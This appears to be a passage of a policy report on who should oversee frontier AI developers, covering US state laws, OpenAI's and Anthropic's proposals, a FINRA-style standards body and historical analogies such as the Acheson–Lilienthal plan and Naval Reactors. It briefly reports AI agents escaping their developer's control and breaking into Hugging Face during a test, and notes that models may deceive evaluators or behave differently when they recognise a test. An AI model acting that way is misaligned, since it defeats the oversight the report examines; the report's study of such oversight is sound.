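A state can take a developer to court for breaking its legal duties, which nobody can do under the accord. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also has a law, SB 315. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups these laws with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes a consensus forming that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks.

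This is a duty to disclose, and a developer doesn't have to wait for anyone's approval. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit either. States could go further. Hashim's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* lists some options already under discussion: accreditation of auditors, safety standards and compulsory outside evaluations. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a Massachusetts senate proposal that would have developers hire independent evaluators every four months to look for catastrophic risks. The developer would still choose the evaluator and presumably pay for the work.

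Two California bills would regulate the outside checkers. The 2025 text of AB 1405 requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which also takes reports of misconduct. A 2025 version of SB 813 has the attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, but it would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injuries. The most such a body could do to a reckless developer is withhold the certificate, which would deny the company some legal protection but wouldn't keep the model off the market.

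A $1 million penalty is also small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. A court's finding that the company had misled the public about safety could hurt it much more, because customers would read the finding and injured people could use it in their own lawsuits. But someone would first have to discover the falsehood, and in a system based on disclosure, most of the evidence comes from the developer.

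### OpenAI's federal blueprint

OpenAI wants Congress to turn this state consensus into national law. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on 2 June 2026, proposes requiring companies to evaluate severe risks, protect model weights and report serious incidents. Large developers would also have to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance. OpenAI opposes blanket protection from liability. It also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks, including California's and New York's.

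The main addition is a compulsory evaluation by CAISI. Once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, it would test the capabilities and safeguards of the most capable models before public release and recommend improvements. But OpenAI rules out giving CAISI any power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would make that decision, publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

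The same document argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. OpenAI can hold both views because it separates making rules from applying them. Congress would decide what every developer has to test and disclose, and each developer would decide what its own results mean for a release. A licensing agency would take over the release decision as well.

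The deadline favours the developer whenever CAISI is short of staff. A company could submit a complicated model late in the year, wait out the deadline and release it without a finished evaluation. OpenAI's blueprint would reduce this risk by giving CAISI more money, faster hiring and access to classified computers before the duty began. But Congress would have to keep up the funding, and a budget cut would make releases easier. If a missed deadline automatically extended the evaluation, the same cut would delay releases instead.

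The blueprint's duty to report incidents also has a gap. It covers "deployed models", but the agents that broke into Hugging Face a month later, in July, were taking part in a test. On a narrow reading, OpenAI wouldn't have had to report the attack under its own proposal. Another part of the plan would partly fill the gap by having assessors certified by CAISI periodically examine how companies use highly capable models internally and how they monitor them.

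### A pause under Anthropic's draft bill

Of these arrangements, only Anthropic's draft would let someone outside the company order a pause. Politico published the text on 16 October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) traces it to a framework that Anthropic released in June. That framework applies only to developers that build very large models and either have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

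Suppose a company with $2 billion in AI revenue plans to release a model on Friday. On Monday, an outside evaluator on the Commerce Department's register discovers that the model can take over the control systems of a regional electricity grid, and that a simple jailbreak defeats its safeguards. The company hired and pays the evaluator, which the draft allows as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

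The evaluator must first decide whether this is an "imminent enumerated risk". The danger must come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. It must also be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attack on a power grid could plausibly meet these conditions, so the evaluator has 72 hours, until Thursday morning, to inform the department.

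The department can't stop the model on its own. Its lawyers must ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. for an order, and no other federal agency may halt the model's development, release or internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Baker Botts mentions no deadline for the department to file or for the judge to rule. If ordinary federal procedure applied, the judge could freeze the release within hours for up to 14 days, and then hear both sides. But if the evaluator used the full 72 hours, the department would have about a day to prepare its case. Without an order by Friday, the company could go ahead with the release.

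Small changes to the example would leave the department without a case. If the model gave expert help with a nerve agent instead, the danger would not be on the list, although the White House accord does mention chemical threats. If the company had not yet set a launch date, its lawyers could argue that the risk was not imminent. A 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster amounts to $10 billion in expected damage, but a judge might not call such an unlikely event foreseeable and imminent.

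The break-in at Hugging Face would have been a difficult case too. The agents had escaped their developer's control, which is on the list, but Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The department would have had to persuade a judge that the next escape could soon cause harm on that scale.

Safety advocates were angry about the draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The events of June support him, because the Commerce Department acted against two Anthropic models by its own order, and under the draft it would have needed a judge. CFO Dive reports that under the FRONTIER Act, the department's own written finding would be enough. Critics also objected that evaluators could certify themselves.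 According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Bullock expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

Cimino replied that the draft translated existing ideas and did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to revise the part that overrides state law, so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also said that Anthropic wanted the department to be able to go to court to block any model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards". That test is better than the one in the leaked text because the evaluator in the example could prove both points on Monday, without predicting the damage or waiting for a launch date. By early November the bill was still a private draft and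 one of several competing proposals.

### Whether a check without a veto is control

The obvious objection to most of these arrangements is that outsiders have no control if they can't refuse anything. Under the accord, an auditor who finds that a company's monitoring has failed tells the board. Under state law, the attorney general might sue months later. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could recommend a repair, and the company would have to explain any refusal in public. In each case the company could keep running the model, so the outsiders would have the power to inspect and the developer would keep the other four powers.

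Supporters answer that inspection changes what other people do. A hospital can refuse to buy a model after a bad report, and a director who ignored a written warning will find it hard to plead ignorance in court. OpenAI would also have the government use its buying power, by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not gone through a recognised safety evaluation. This pressure can work well on a product that is for sale, but it is weaker during testing and internal deployment, when there may be no customers to lose. It also depends on somebody publishing the findings.

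Anthropic's draft gives a judge the power to stop a model. Under the draft, the evaluator investigates, the department brings the case and the court decides, whereas a licensing agency would both investigate a developer and rule on its application. A federal judge serves for life, doesn't sell AI and can't take orders from the president. The judge lacks technical knowledge, but the evaluator can supply it. Bullock, who considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might still limit the government's emergency powers, because a president could abuse them against a company he disliked.

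The court protects a developer from a hostile administration but does nothing about one that is too friendly, because only the Commerce Department can bring a case. If the Secretary chose not to, the judge would never see the evaluator's report, and no other federal agency could step in. Anthropic could fix this by letting evaluators or state attorneys general bring cases too, though companies would then face more weak ones.

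The draft also places the burden of proof on the government, so a model would stay in use when the evidence was inconclusive. Supporters can defend this for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, since the company can switch it off if clearer evidence shows it is dangerous. The defence doesn't work for open-weight models, which nobody can switch off after release. To stop one in time, the government would have to prove an imminent danger before anyone outside the company had used the model.

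## The case for an industry-funded body under public supervision

A licence or a court order needs a new law, and a company can ignore an auditor it hired. A third group therefore proposes that the industry pay for a separate body, supervised by a public agency, to set rules and test models. The proposal is based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees stockbrokers in the United States.

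FINRA is a private organisation with more than 3,000 member firms. It writes rules on how brokers must treat their customers, inspects the firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The firms fund it through fees, and federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, approves FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and inspects FINRA itself.

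FINRA mostly polices conduct, though. It doesn't test a share for safety before a broker may sell it, whereas an AI body would have to judge the product.

### The Hassabis proposal

The best-known version of the idea comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026, he called on the United States to create a Standards Body for frontier AI under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he wants a majority of the board to be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need a large budget for world-class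 staff and for the computing power to run large-scale tests.

A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it reached certain scores on benchmarks (standard tests) that the body chose and regularly updated. Its maker would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their systems, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. The scheme could cover open and closed models from any country, and would exempt models below the threshold.

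If the body raised the threshold each time the best models improved, a model could fall below it while still being able to break into a hospital's network. Hassabis told Axios that today's cyber capabilities could be in open-source models within 18 months. A fixed threshold for each dangerous capability would cover those models, but it would also bring more small developers under the rules every year.

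At first, labs would voluntarily share their models for review "up to 30 days before release". The body would test for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. It would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories on national security matters. Labs would help develop the first tests, which the body might update every quarter. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass.

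Read literally, "up to 30 days" sets no minimum. A developer would comply even if it handed over its model three days before launch, which is all the time Apollo Research had with Astra. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described the plan as asking for at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger rule. Either way, the review would miss accidents during earlier testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

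Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US market. The body could then block a release, much as a licensing agency can. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration to have that power, and Axios concluded that the two men differ mainly on who should hold it.

Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs if the situation became serious enough. He doesn't say who would declare a slowdown, how long it could last or what would happen to a lab that refused. Still, this power may be one of the best reasons for public supervision. US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit their output, so companies that arranged a slowdown among themselves could face lawsuits. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did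 not apply to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had put them under the SEC's supervision. Congress could similarly protect an AI slowdown by giving a public agency the power to approve and end it.

### How the plan stalled in Washington

In early July, shortly before Hassabis published his essay, the Trump administration's outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said it would not introduce formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). An industry-funded body that began with voluntary tests looked like a way to get oversight without licensing.

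Three days after the essay, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already helped to develop a plan for such a body, which would report to the SEC. Banks wanted protection from AI-driven cyberattacks, and AI companies wanted predictable rules after the June export controls. Both industries would help to set the safety standards. It was unclear which tests the body would require, who would fund it, and what role the SEC would play in overseeing AI companies.

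A draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation then circulated inside the administration but stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. It probably stalled because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk separately told Trump that they preferred his light-touch approach, according to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times. They were concerned about who would be chosen for the body, and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set it up.

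All three men had business reasons to object. Meta and Musk's xAI compete with those developers, and Nvidia might sell fewer chips if there were a slowdown. But a company has good reason to fear a body that its rivals help to run and that can delay its products. Musk had called the Hassabis plan "a thoughtful framework overall" in July, so he may have objected more to the likely members than to the idea.

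FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* reported that by mid-September Bessent himself was warning Congress against regulatory capture by the large labs. Two weeks later, six companies signed the White House accord instead.

### What industry money can buy

The plan's failure in Washington doesn't settle whether it was a good one. Supporters can argue first that a levy on industry would provide more money for testing than the government does now. Testing a frontier model takes people who could earn far more at the company that built it, and enough computing power to run the model thousands of times. CAISI has only about $15 million a year, according to Sexton. A 0.1% levy on the revenue of a single developer with $50 billion in sales would raise $50 million. The body could also pay market salaries, since its staff would not be civil servants.

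FINRA shows that industry fees can support serious technical work. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said it had used machine learning for about a decade and now searches exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes) for fraud and anomalies, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He was describing his own department, and market surveillance is an older field than AI model testing. Still, few public agencies could have paid for such work on an ordinary budget.

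A private body could also change its tests faster than a federal agency, which usually has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, a process that often takes more than a year. A body that copied FINRA exactly would lose part of this advantage, because the SEC must approve FINRA's rule changes and can take up to 240 days to decide on a contested one. For AI, the public agency could approve the limits on risk and let the body change the tests that measure that risk.

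The last advantage is industry support. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the Hassabis plan, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful". Kahn reported that even David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and a frequent opponent of technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier models. Companies that accept a body are more likely to show it their unreleased models, which matters most while the tests are voluntary. A common review also reduces the risk that a company will lose customers to a rival by delaying a model, because the rival has to wait for the same tests.

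### FINRA's record

An industry-funded body might go easy on the companies that pay for it. Kahn collects several such complaints about FINRA. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerage firms over the investors it is supposed to protect. Whistleblowers say it did little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger firms find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to comply.

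FINRA has also been slow to use its power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. In the first year it had this power, it labeled no firms. SLCG Economic Consulting used public information about customer complaints, regulatory events and ties to expelled firms to identify at least 13 that it thought should have been labeled. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers. But if it is right about even a few of the 13, it is hard to explain why FINRA labeled none.

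A government agency might not have done better. The SEC received repeated warnings about Bernard Madoff's investment fraud but failed to uncover it for years. The SEC's failure limits what can be concluded about industry funding from the comparison, but it also weakens the plan, which relies on a public agency to correct the private body's mistakes.

An AI body would depend on the companies that fund it more than FINRA depends on its members. FINRA has thousands of members, and they can't leave without giving up their business. Perhaps five companies would provide most of an AI body's funding, and any of them could withdraw during the voluntary stage. If they paid equal shares, the first to leave would take a fifth of that funding with it. A statutory levy would solve this problem, but only Congress can impose one.

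Appointments to the body's board matter as much as its funding. FINRA has more public governors than industry ones, but public members' conflicts of interest can change over time and pull a board away from its public duties. Eminent researchers aren't necessarily independent either. Of the three who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun each spent about a decade working for a large AI company. Hinton left Google in 2023 and became one of the industry's best-known critics, so a past employer doesn't determine how someone will vote. Current shareholdings and hopes of a future job are probably better warning signs, and the public agency could bar members from holding shares in the industry or taking jobs in it later.

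Graham Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but thinks they should never be all of it.

### Who chooses the tester

The 2008 financial crisis provides a harsher comparison. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article of 23 July by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, calls credit ratings the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at NIST, the US standards institute.

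A credit rating is an agency's estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay. Before 2008, banks that packaged home loans into securities chose which agency would rate them and paid its fee. A bank could consult several agencies and hire the most favourable, so a strict agency lost business. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crash for the US government, reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Part of this was due to mistaken forecasts of house prices, which an honest agency could also have made.

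The comparison fits the White House accord better than it fits FINRA, because a developer under the accord chooses its auditor, while a single AI body like FINRA would have no competitors. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses, among other designs, "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses several private regulators and each developer picks one. Competition may produce better tests, but the same danger arises because a developer can look for the most lenient regulator, so the government has to check the results.

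Four economists tested a remedy for this conflict of interest in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants. The plants had to undergo regular pollution audits, and each normally chose and paid its own auditor. Working with the state's environmental regulator, the researchers moved about half of the plants, chosen at random, to a new system:

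- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A common pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical teams repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, about a fifth of the typical variation between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new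 one, so the arrangements seem to have mattered more than the auditors' characters.

The experiment suggests that paid outsiders can examine a company honestly if it controls neither their appointment nor their fee. For AI, a body with a common budget would meet part of this condition. But AI companies might sit on the board that hires the testers and sets their budget, whereas the plants in Gujarat did not run the pool. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the main results can't show whether the pool alone would have worked.

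The repeat measurements would be hardest to copy for AI. A second team can put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. But two honest teams could disagree about whether a model can help build a biological weapon, and the model may behave differently if it recognises the test. There are also few frontier developers, so testers would keep meeting the same companies and might want jobs there. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that broke the rules, and a truthful report would probably change an AI company's behaviour less if nobody had a similar power over its models.

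Finance has not adopted the remedy. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities, but the final law required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never put it into effect.

### Separating standards from funding

Nguyen and colleagues go further than a common pool. They would divide an AI body's work into three functions, with separate organisations and budgets from the start:

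- Safety specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. No money from AI companies should pay for this work.
- Infrastructure means the shared tools that make one tester's results comparable with another's. AI companies would fund it, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that maintains AI benchmarks.
- Evaluation means testing the models themselves. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do it, such as RAND, which knows classified defence research, together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, which knows civil rights.

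The division suits the likely costs. A few dozen experts can write a standard, while running tests takes data centres and many engineers. Industry could therefore pay for the expensive equipment without influencing the pass mark. But Nguyen and colleagues don't name a source for the neutral money. The government is the obvious source, but it also wants to use the models, and private foundations may own shares in AI companies.

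Contracts lasting several years would also tie money to access. Testers now see a model at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A company that disliked a finding could keep paying but refuse to share its next model. A longer contract would commit it to both funding and access, including access to unreleased internal systems. Covering those systems would fill the largest gap in the Hassabis plan, which starts its review shortly before release.

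Unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every frontier model would attract foreign spies, and some of its findings would be state secrets. Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose that the body publish ratings, give confidential findings to the developer and give classified details to the government. A small group with security clearances would pass on what the intelligence agencies know about threats, but the government would not write the tests.

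Foreign governments may also distrust a body that American companies fund, so the three would reserve seats for US allies. Access to the US market gives foreign developers a reason to take part, but Kahn points out that it gives none to a government that builds a model only for its own armed forces.

### From voluntary to compulsory tests

The Hassabis plan does not specify who would decide that the tests had become "effective and robust". A lab that did badly could argue that the tests weren't ready, and if the body replaced some of them every quarter, there would always be a new test with no track record. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, who leads research at the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, accepts the practical case for a voluntary start but demands "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. Bengio also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards.

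FINRA's history supports him. Congress allowed brokers to form self-regulatory associations in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor registered with the SEC the following year. Most firms had a strong reason to join because members gave one another better prices, but Congress didn't make membership compulsory until 1983, 44 years after the registration. AI developers could release dozens of generations of models in that time.

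If Congress required every model to pass testing by next year, bad tests might block safe models and approve dangerous ones. Nguyen and colleagues warn that there is no settled science of testing frontier models and that early results should be trusted only provisionally. They would rather certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring than a single model at one point in time.

Congress could reduce this risk by requiring developers to submit their models for testing before requiring the models to pass. Developers could start submitting models at once, even if the tests were poor, because the testers would learn from testing them. The requirement to pass could then take effect on fixed dates, one capability at a time, starting with those that testers measure best.

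The public agency would probably have to confirm a refusal before it took effect. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the court thought the Constitution probably doesn't let a private body use so much power unsupervised. A court could apply the same reasoning to a private body that kept a company's main product off the market. The agency would then need its own experts to judge the refusal, so taxpayers would pay for some of the scarce expertise that industry was meant to fund.

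## The case for one body that both builds and controls

The three positions so far leave companies to build frontier models and differ on who should check them. In 1946 five consultants to the US State Department concluded that a separate checker for atomic energy would fail. They wanted the body that controlled atomic energy to do the dangerous work itself. David Lilienthal, who ran the government-owned Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and three executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries.

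Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) set out the argument in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official whose committee they advised. They began by trying to design a good inspection system but changed their minds over seven weeks of study.

### Why inspectors would fall behind

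The usual proposal at the time was a treaty in which every nation promised not to make atomic bombs and let inspectors check. But a reactor built for power can also make plutonium, and peaceful and military work are the same for much of the way from the mine to the bomb. Finding a working reactor doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors have to follow the material through every later stage and show that somebody diverted some of it. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, a factory that enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check individual employees as well as instruments and accounts, and keep track of where scientists worked.

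The consultants doubted that able people would want to search foreign factories for signs of bad faith. They thought inspectors would have a motive "pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". They expected the job to attract the sort of men who had once joined Prohibition squads, whereas a growing industry such as air transport could hire the young people it wanted.

Even a good inspectorate would lose its knowledge over time, because it would not be doing the work itself. Inspectors can't look for a kind of factory they have never heard of, and a nation that wanted to cheat would hide the discovery that made cheating possible. The enrichment plants of 1946 were hard to conceal because they were enormous and used huge amounts of electricity, but the consultants pointed out that no law of nature required this. The gas centrifuges that later replaced diffusion do in fact need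 only about a fiftieth of the electricity.

The underlying problem was rivalry between nations. If every country is allowed to run reactors, each has to worry that its neighbour is secretly preparing a bomb, and that worry is a reason to prepare one too. More inspectors wouldn't remove this motive, and they might even add to the friction, because every visit would be an open sign of distrust.

### An authority that owns the mines

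The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium reactors. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do the safer work under its licences, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine or running reactors on "denatured" fuel. The authority would first treat this fuel so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it.

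Ownership would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the authority may mine uranium, any other uranium mine is illegal, and inspectors would no longer have to prove what its owner intended to do with the ore. The consultants still expected some secret operations, but thought a programme large enough to be a threat would involve too many separate illegal steps to stay hidden.

An authority that designed its own plants could also make them easy to check. It might leave a deposit unmined because the ore would be hard to account for, or choose the enrichment method that offered fewer opportunities for theft. An outside inspector has to work with whatever design the builder chose. The authority's engineers would visit national reactors mainly to give technical advice, and would notice things that someone sent only to police the reactors would miss.

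Finally, the authority's researchers would be the first to know when something safe had become dangerous. For example, the consultants hoped that denaturing would make plutonium unsuitable for bombs, but warned that new methods might change this. In 1962 the United States exploded a device containing plutonium that it later described as reactor-grade. A body with its own weapons research could have changed which reactors it classed as safe, while inspectors with a fixed list might have kept approving dangerous ones.

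This last argument is weaker than the one about ownership because it shows only that a controller needs a builder's knowledge, which the controller could get by running a few research reactors of its own. The argument about ownership does imply that the controller must take over the dangerous work, but it holds only if there is a scarce material that everyone needs and all the serious rivals join.

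### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), Baruch resented the early publication of the consultants' report because he didn't want to be a "messenger boy". On 14 June 1946 he proposed an authority much like the one the consultants had proposed, though it would "control or own" the dangerous activities, which allowed for control without ownership.

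His main addition was punishment for listed violations, such as possessing an atomic weapon. He proposed that no country could use its veto in the UN Security Council to escape the penalty. Mexico proposed an amendment that went further, denying every government a veto over the authority's work and over inspections (United Nations, 1946). Under his plan, the United States would destroy its bombs once the authority was in place.

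Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Nations would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and then work out a control system. He also refused to give up the veto. Under the American order, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to an international agency while the United States still had the only bombs. Gromyko's plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check whether others were building them.

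In October the UN's scientific committee reported that it saw no technical reason why control couldn't work. The report made no difference to the politics, and the negotiators admitted a stalemate in May 1948. The talks ended in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet test.

The authority was never set up, so its rejection can't show how well it would have worked. But the failure of the talks counts against the plan as a practical proposal. The consultants thought that rivalry made inspection hopeless, and the same rivalry stopped the United States and the Soviet Union from agreeing on joint ownership. Wu faults the American side for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviets needed. Better diplomacy might have helped a little, but Stalin had already ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and it is hard to imagine him handing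 his uranium mines to any international body.

Inspection has also done better than the consultants expected. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors that nations own, and 80 years later only nine countries have nuclear weapons, though alliances and the cost of a weapons programme account for part of that. The agency's inspectors did miss Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, mostly because it was at sites they weren't visiting, which is the kind of failure the consultants predicted.

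### The US Navy's reactors

The best working example of one body that both builds and controls is Naval Reactors, a much smaller organisation that has run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme since the late 1940s. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it until 1982. It designs the reactors through its own laboratories, sets the manufacturing standards, trains the operators, writes the operating rules and oversees maintenance and disposal. An executive order of 1982, which Congress later wrote into law, keeps these tasks under one director who serves for eight years.

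Operators spend months in a classroom and then months running a real reactor on land or on a moored ship before they join a crew. Rickover interviewed the officers who applied himself, and often rejected them. The office has its own representatives at shipyards and laboratories, who report to headquarters and don't depend on the yard's managers for promotion.

By the Navy's count, its reactors have run for a combined total of more than 7,000 years and driven ships over 160 million miles without a reactor accident. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines, *Thresher* in 1963 with 129 people aboard and *Scorpion* in 1968 with 99, but didn't attribute either loss to a reactor accident. Investigators thought a leak had probably caused *Thresher*'s reactor to shut down, leaving the submarine without the power to surface. The shutdown, which was meant to protect the reactor, may have contributed to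 the loss of the ship. Naval Reactors later found a way to restart reactors faster.

The Navy's clean record is less conclusive than it looks. American civil power plants have had one major accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the Navy could have expected one or two by now, with about a one-in-four chance of none. Its record is more impressive when compared with those of other armed services. In 1961 an Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed three operators. The same year, a reactor on the Soviet submarine *K-19* lost its coolant, and radiation killed eight of the crew within weeks. In 1985 another Soviet submarine's reactor exploded during refuelling and killed ten people.

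The Army and the Soviet navy also built reactors for their own use, so putting everything under one roof isn't enough. Naval Reactors had unusually favourable conditions:

- It has one user, and that user has strong reasons to care about safety. Crews live within metres of the reactor, and an accident could close foreign ports to every American nuclear ship.
- It has stayed almost entirely with one family of reactors, cooled by pressurised water. Rickover tried liquid sodium in the submarine *Seawolf*, had trouble with it and replaced it. The Army built only eight small reactors, of several designs.
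- Its leaders stay for a long time. A director who approves a new part will probably still be there when the first ones wear out.

Naval Reactors both develops and controls the Navy's reactors, but it is partly independent of the fleet that uses them. Rickover held posts in both the Navy and the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency for nuclear technology, and could use the authority of one post to resist pressure from the other. Today's director answers to both the Navy and the Department of Energy, so a fleet commander who wants a ship at sea can't overrule the office on reactor safety.

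Nobody oversaw the office itself with the same independence. In 1985 the Navy censured Rickover, by then retired, for accepting gifts worth more than $60,000 from General Dynamics, a submarine builder whose work he had supervised. In 2014 it expelled at least 34 sailors over a cheating ring at a nuclear training site that had gone undetected for about seven years. Neither the gifts nor the cheating caused an accident, but both went on for years inside an organisation known for its strictness.

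### NASA after Columbia

NASA's space shuttle programme shows what can happen when the people who have to keep a schedule also decide which risks are acceptable. During the launch of *Columbia* in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the left wing. Engineers wanted the wing photographed in orbit, but managers didn't pursue this. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and the managers saw it as a maintenance problem. The shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

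The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the shuttle programme could waive its own technical requirements and funded much of the safety staff who were supposed to question it. The board's August 2003 report recommended an independent technical authority that would own the requirements, be the only body able to waive them, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board had studied Naval Reactors, the best example of combining the roles, as one of its models, and that example helped persuade it that the programme's managers shouldn't control the programme's technical rules.

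NASA took much of the advice. In 2003 it opened an engineering and safety centre that could do its own analyses. In 2005 it gave technical authority to the chief engineer, who delegated it to specialists outside the shuttle programme. A year later it moved most of that authority to engineering leaders at its field centres, who were also outside the programme's chain of command.

The new arrangement was soon tested. Before a shuttle launch in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against flying because foam might again damage the shuttle. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled them. They didn't appeal, because the crew could have taken shelter in the International Space Station. The flight ended safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. Unlike in 2003, the objection had reached the administrator, who had to decide openly, but he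 also ran the organisation that wanted to fly.

### A single AI project

Both 1946 arguments have counterparts in AI. A model that learns to find software flaws for defenders also learns to find them for attackers, so an inspector who discovers a large training run knows little about its purpose. AI also depends on a scarce material, advanced chips. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while the goods covered by nuclear export controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. If only one project could lawfully carry out the largest training runs, any other run of that size would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

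The comparison has limits. A bomb always needs fissile material, but better-designed models need fewer chips. Someone who steals a trained model's weights also needs far fewer chips to run the model than the developer needed to train it.

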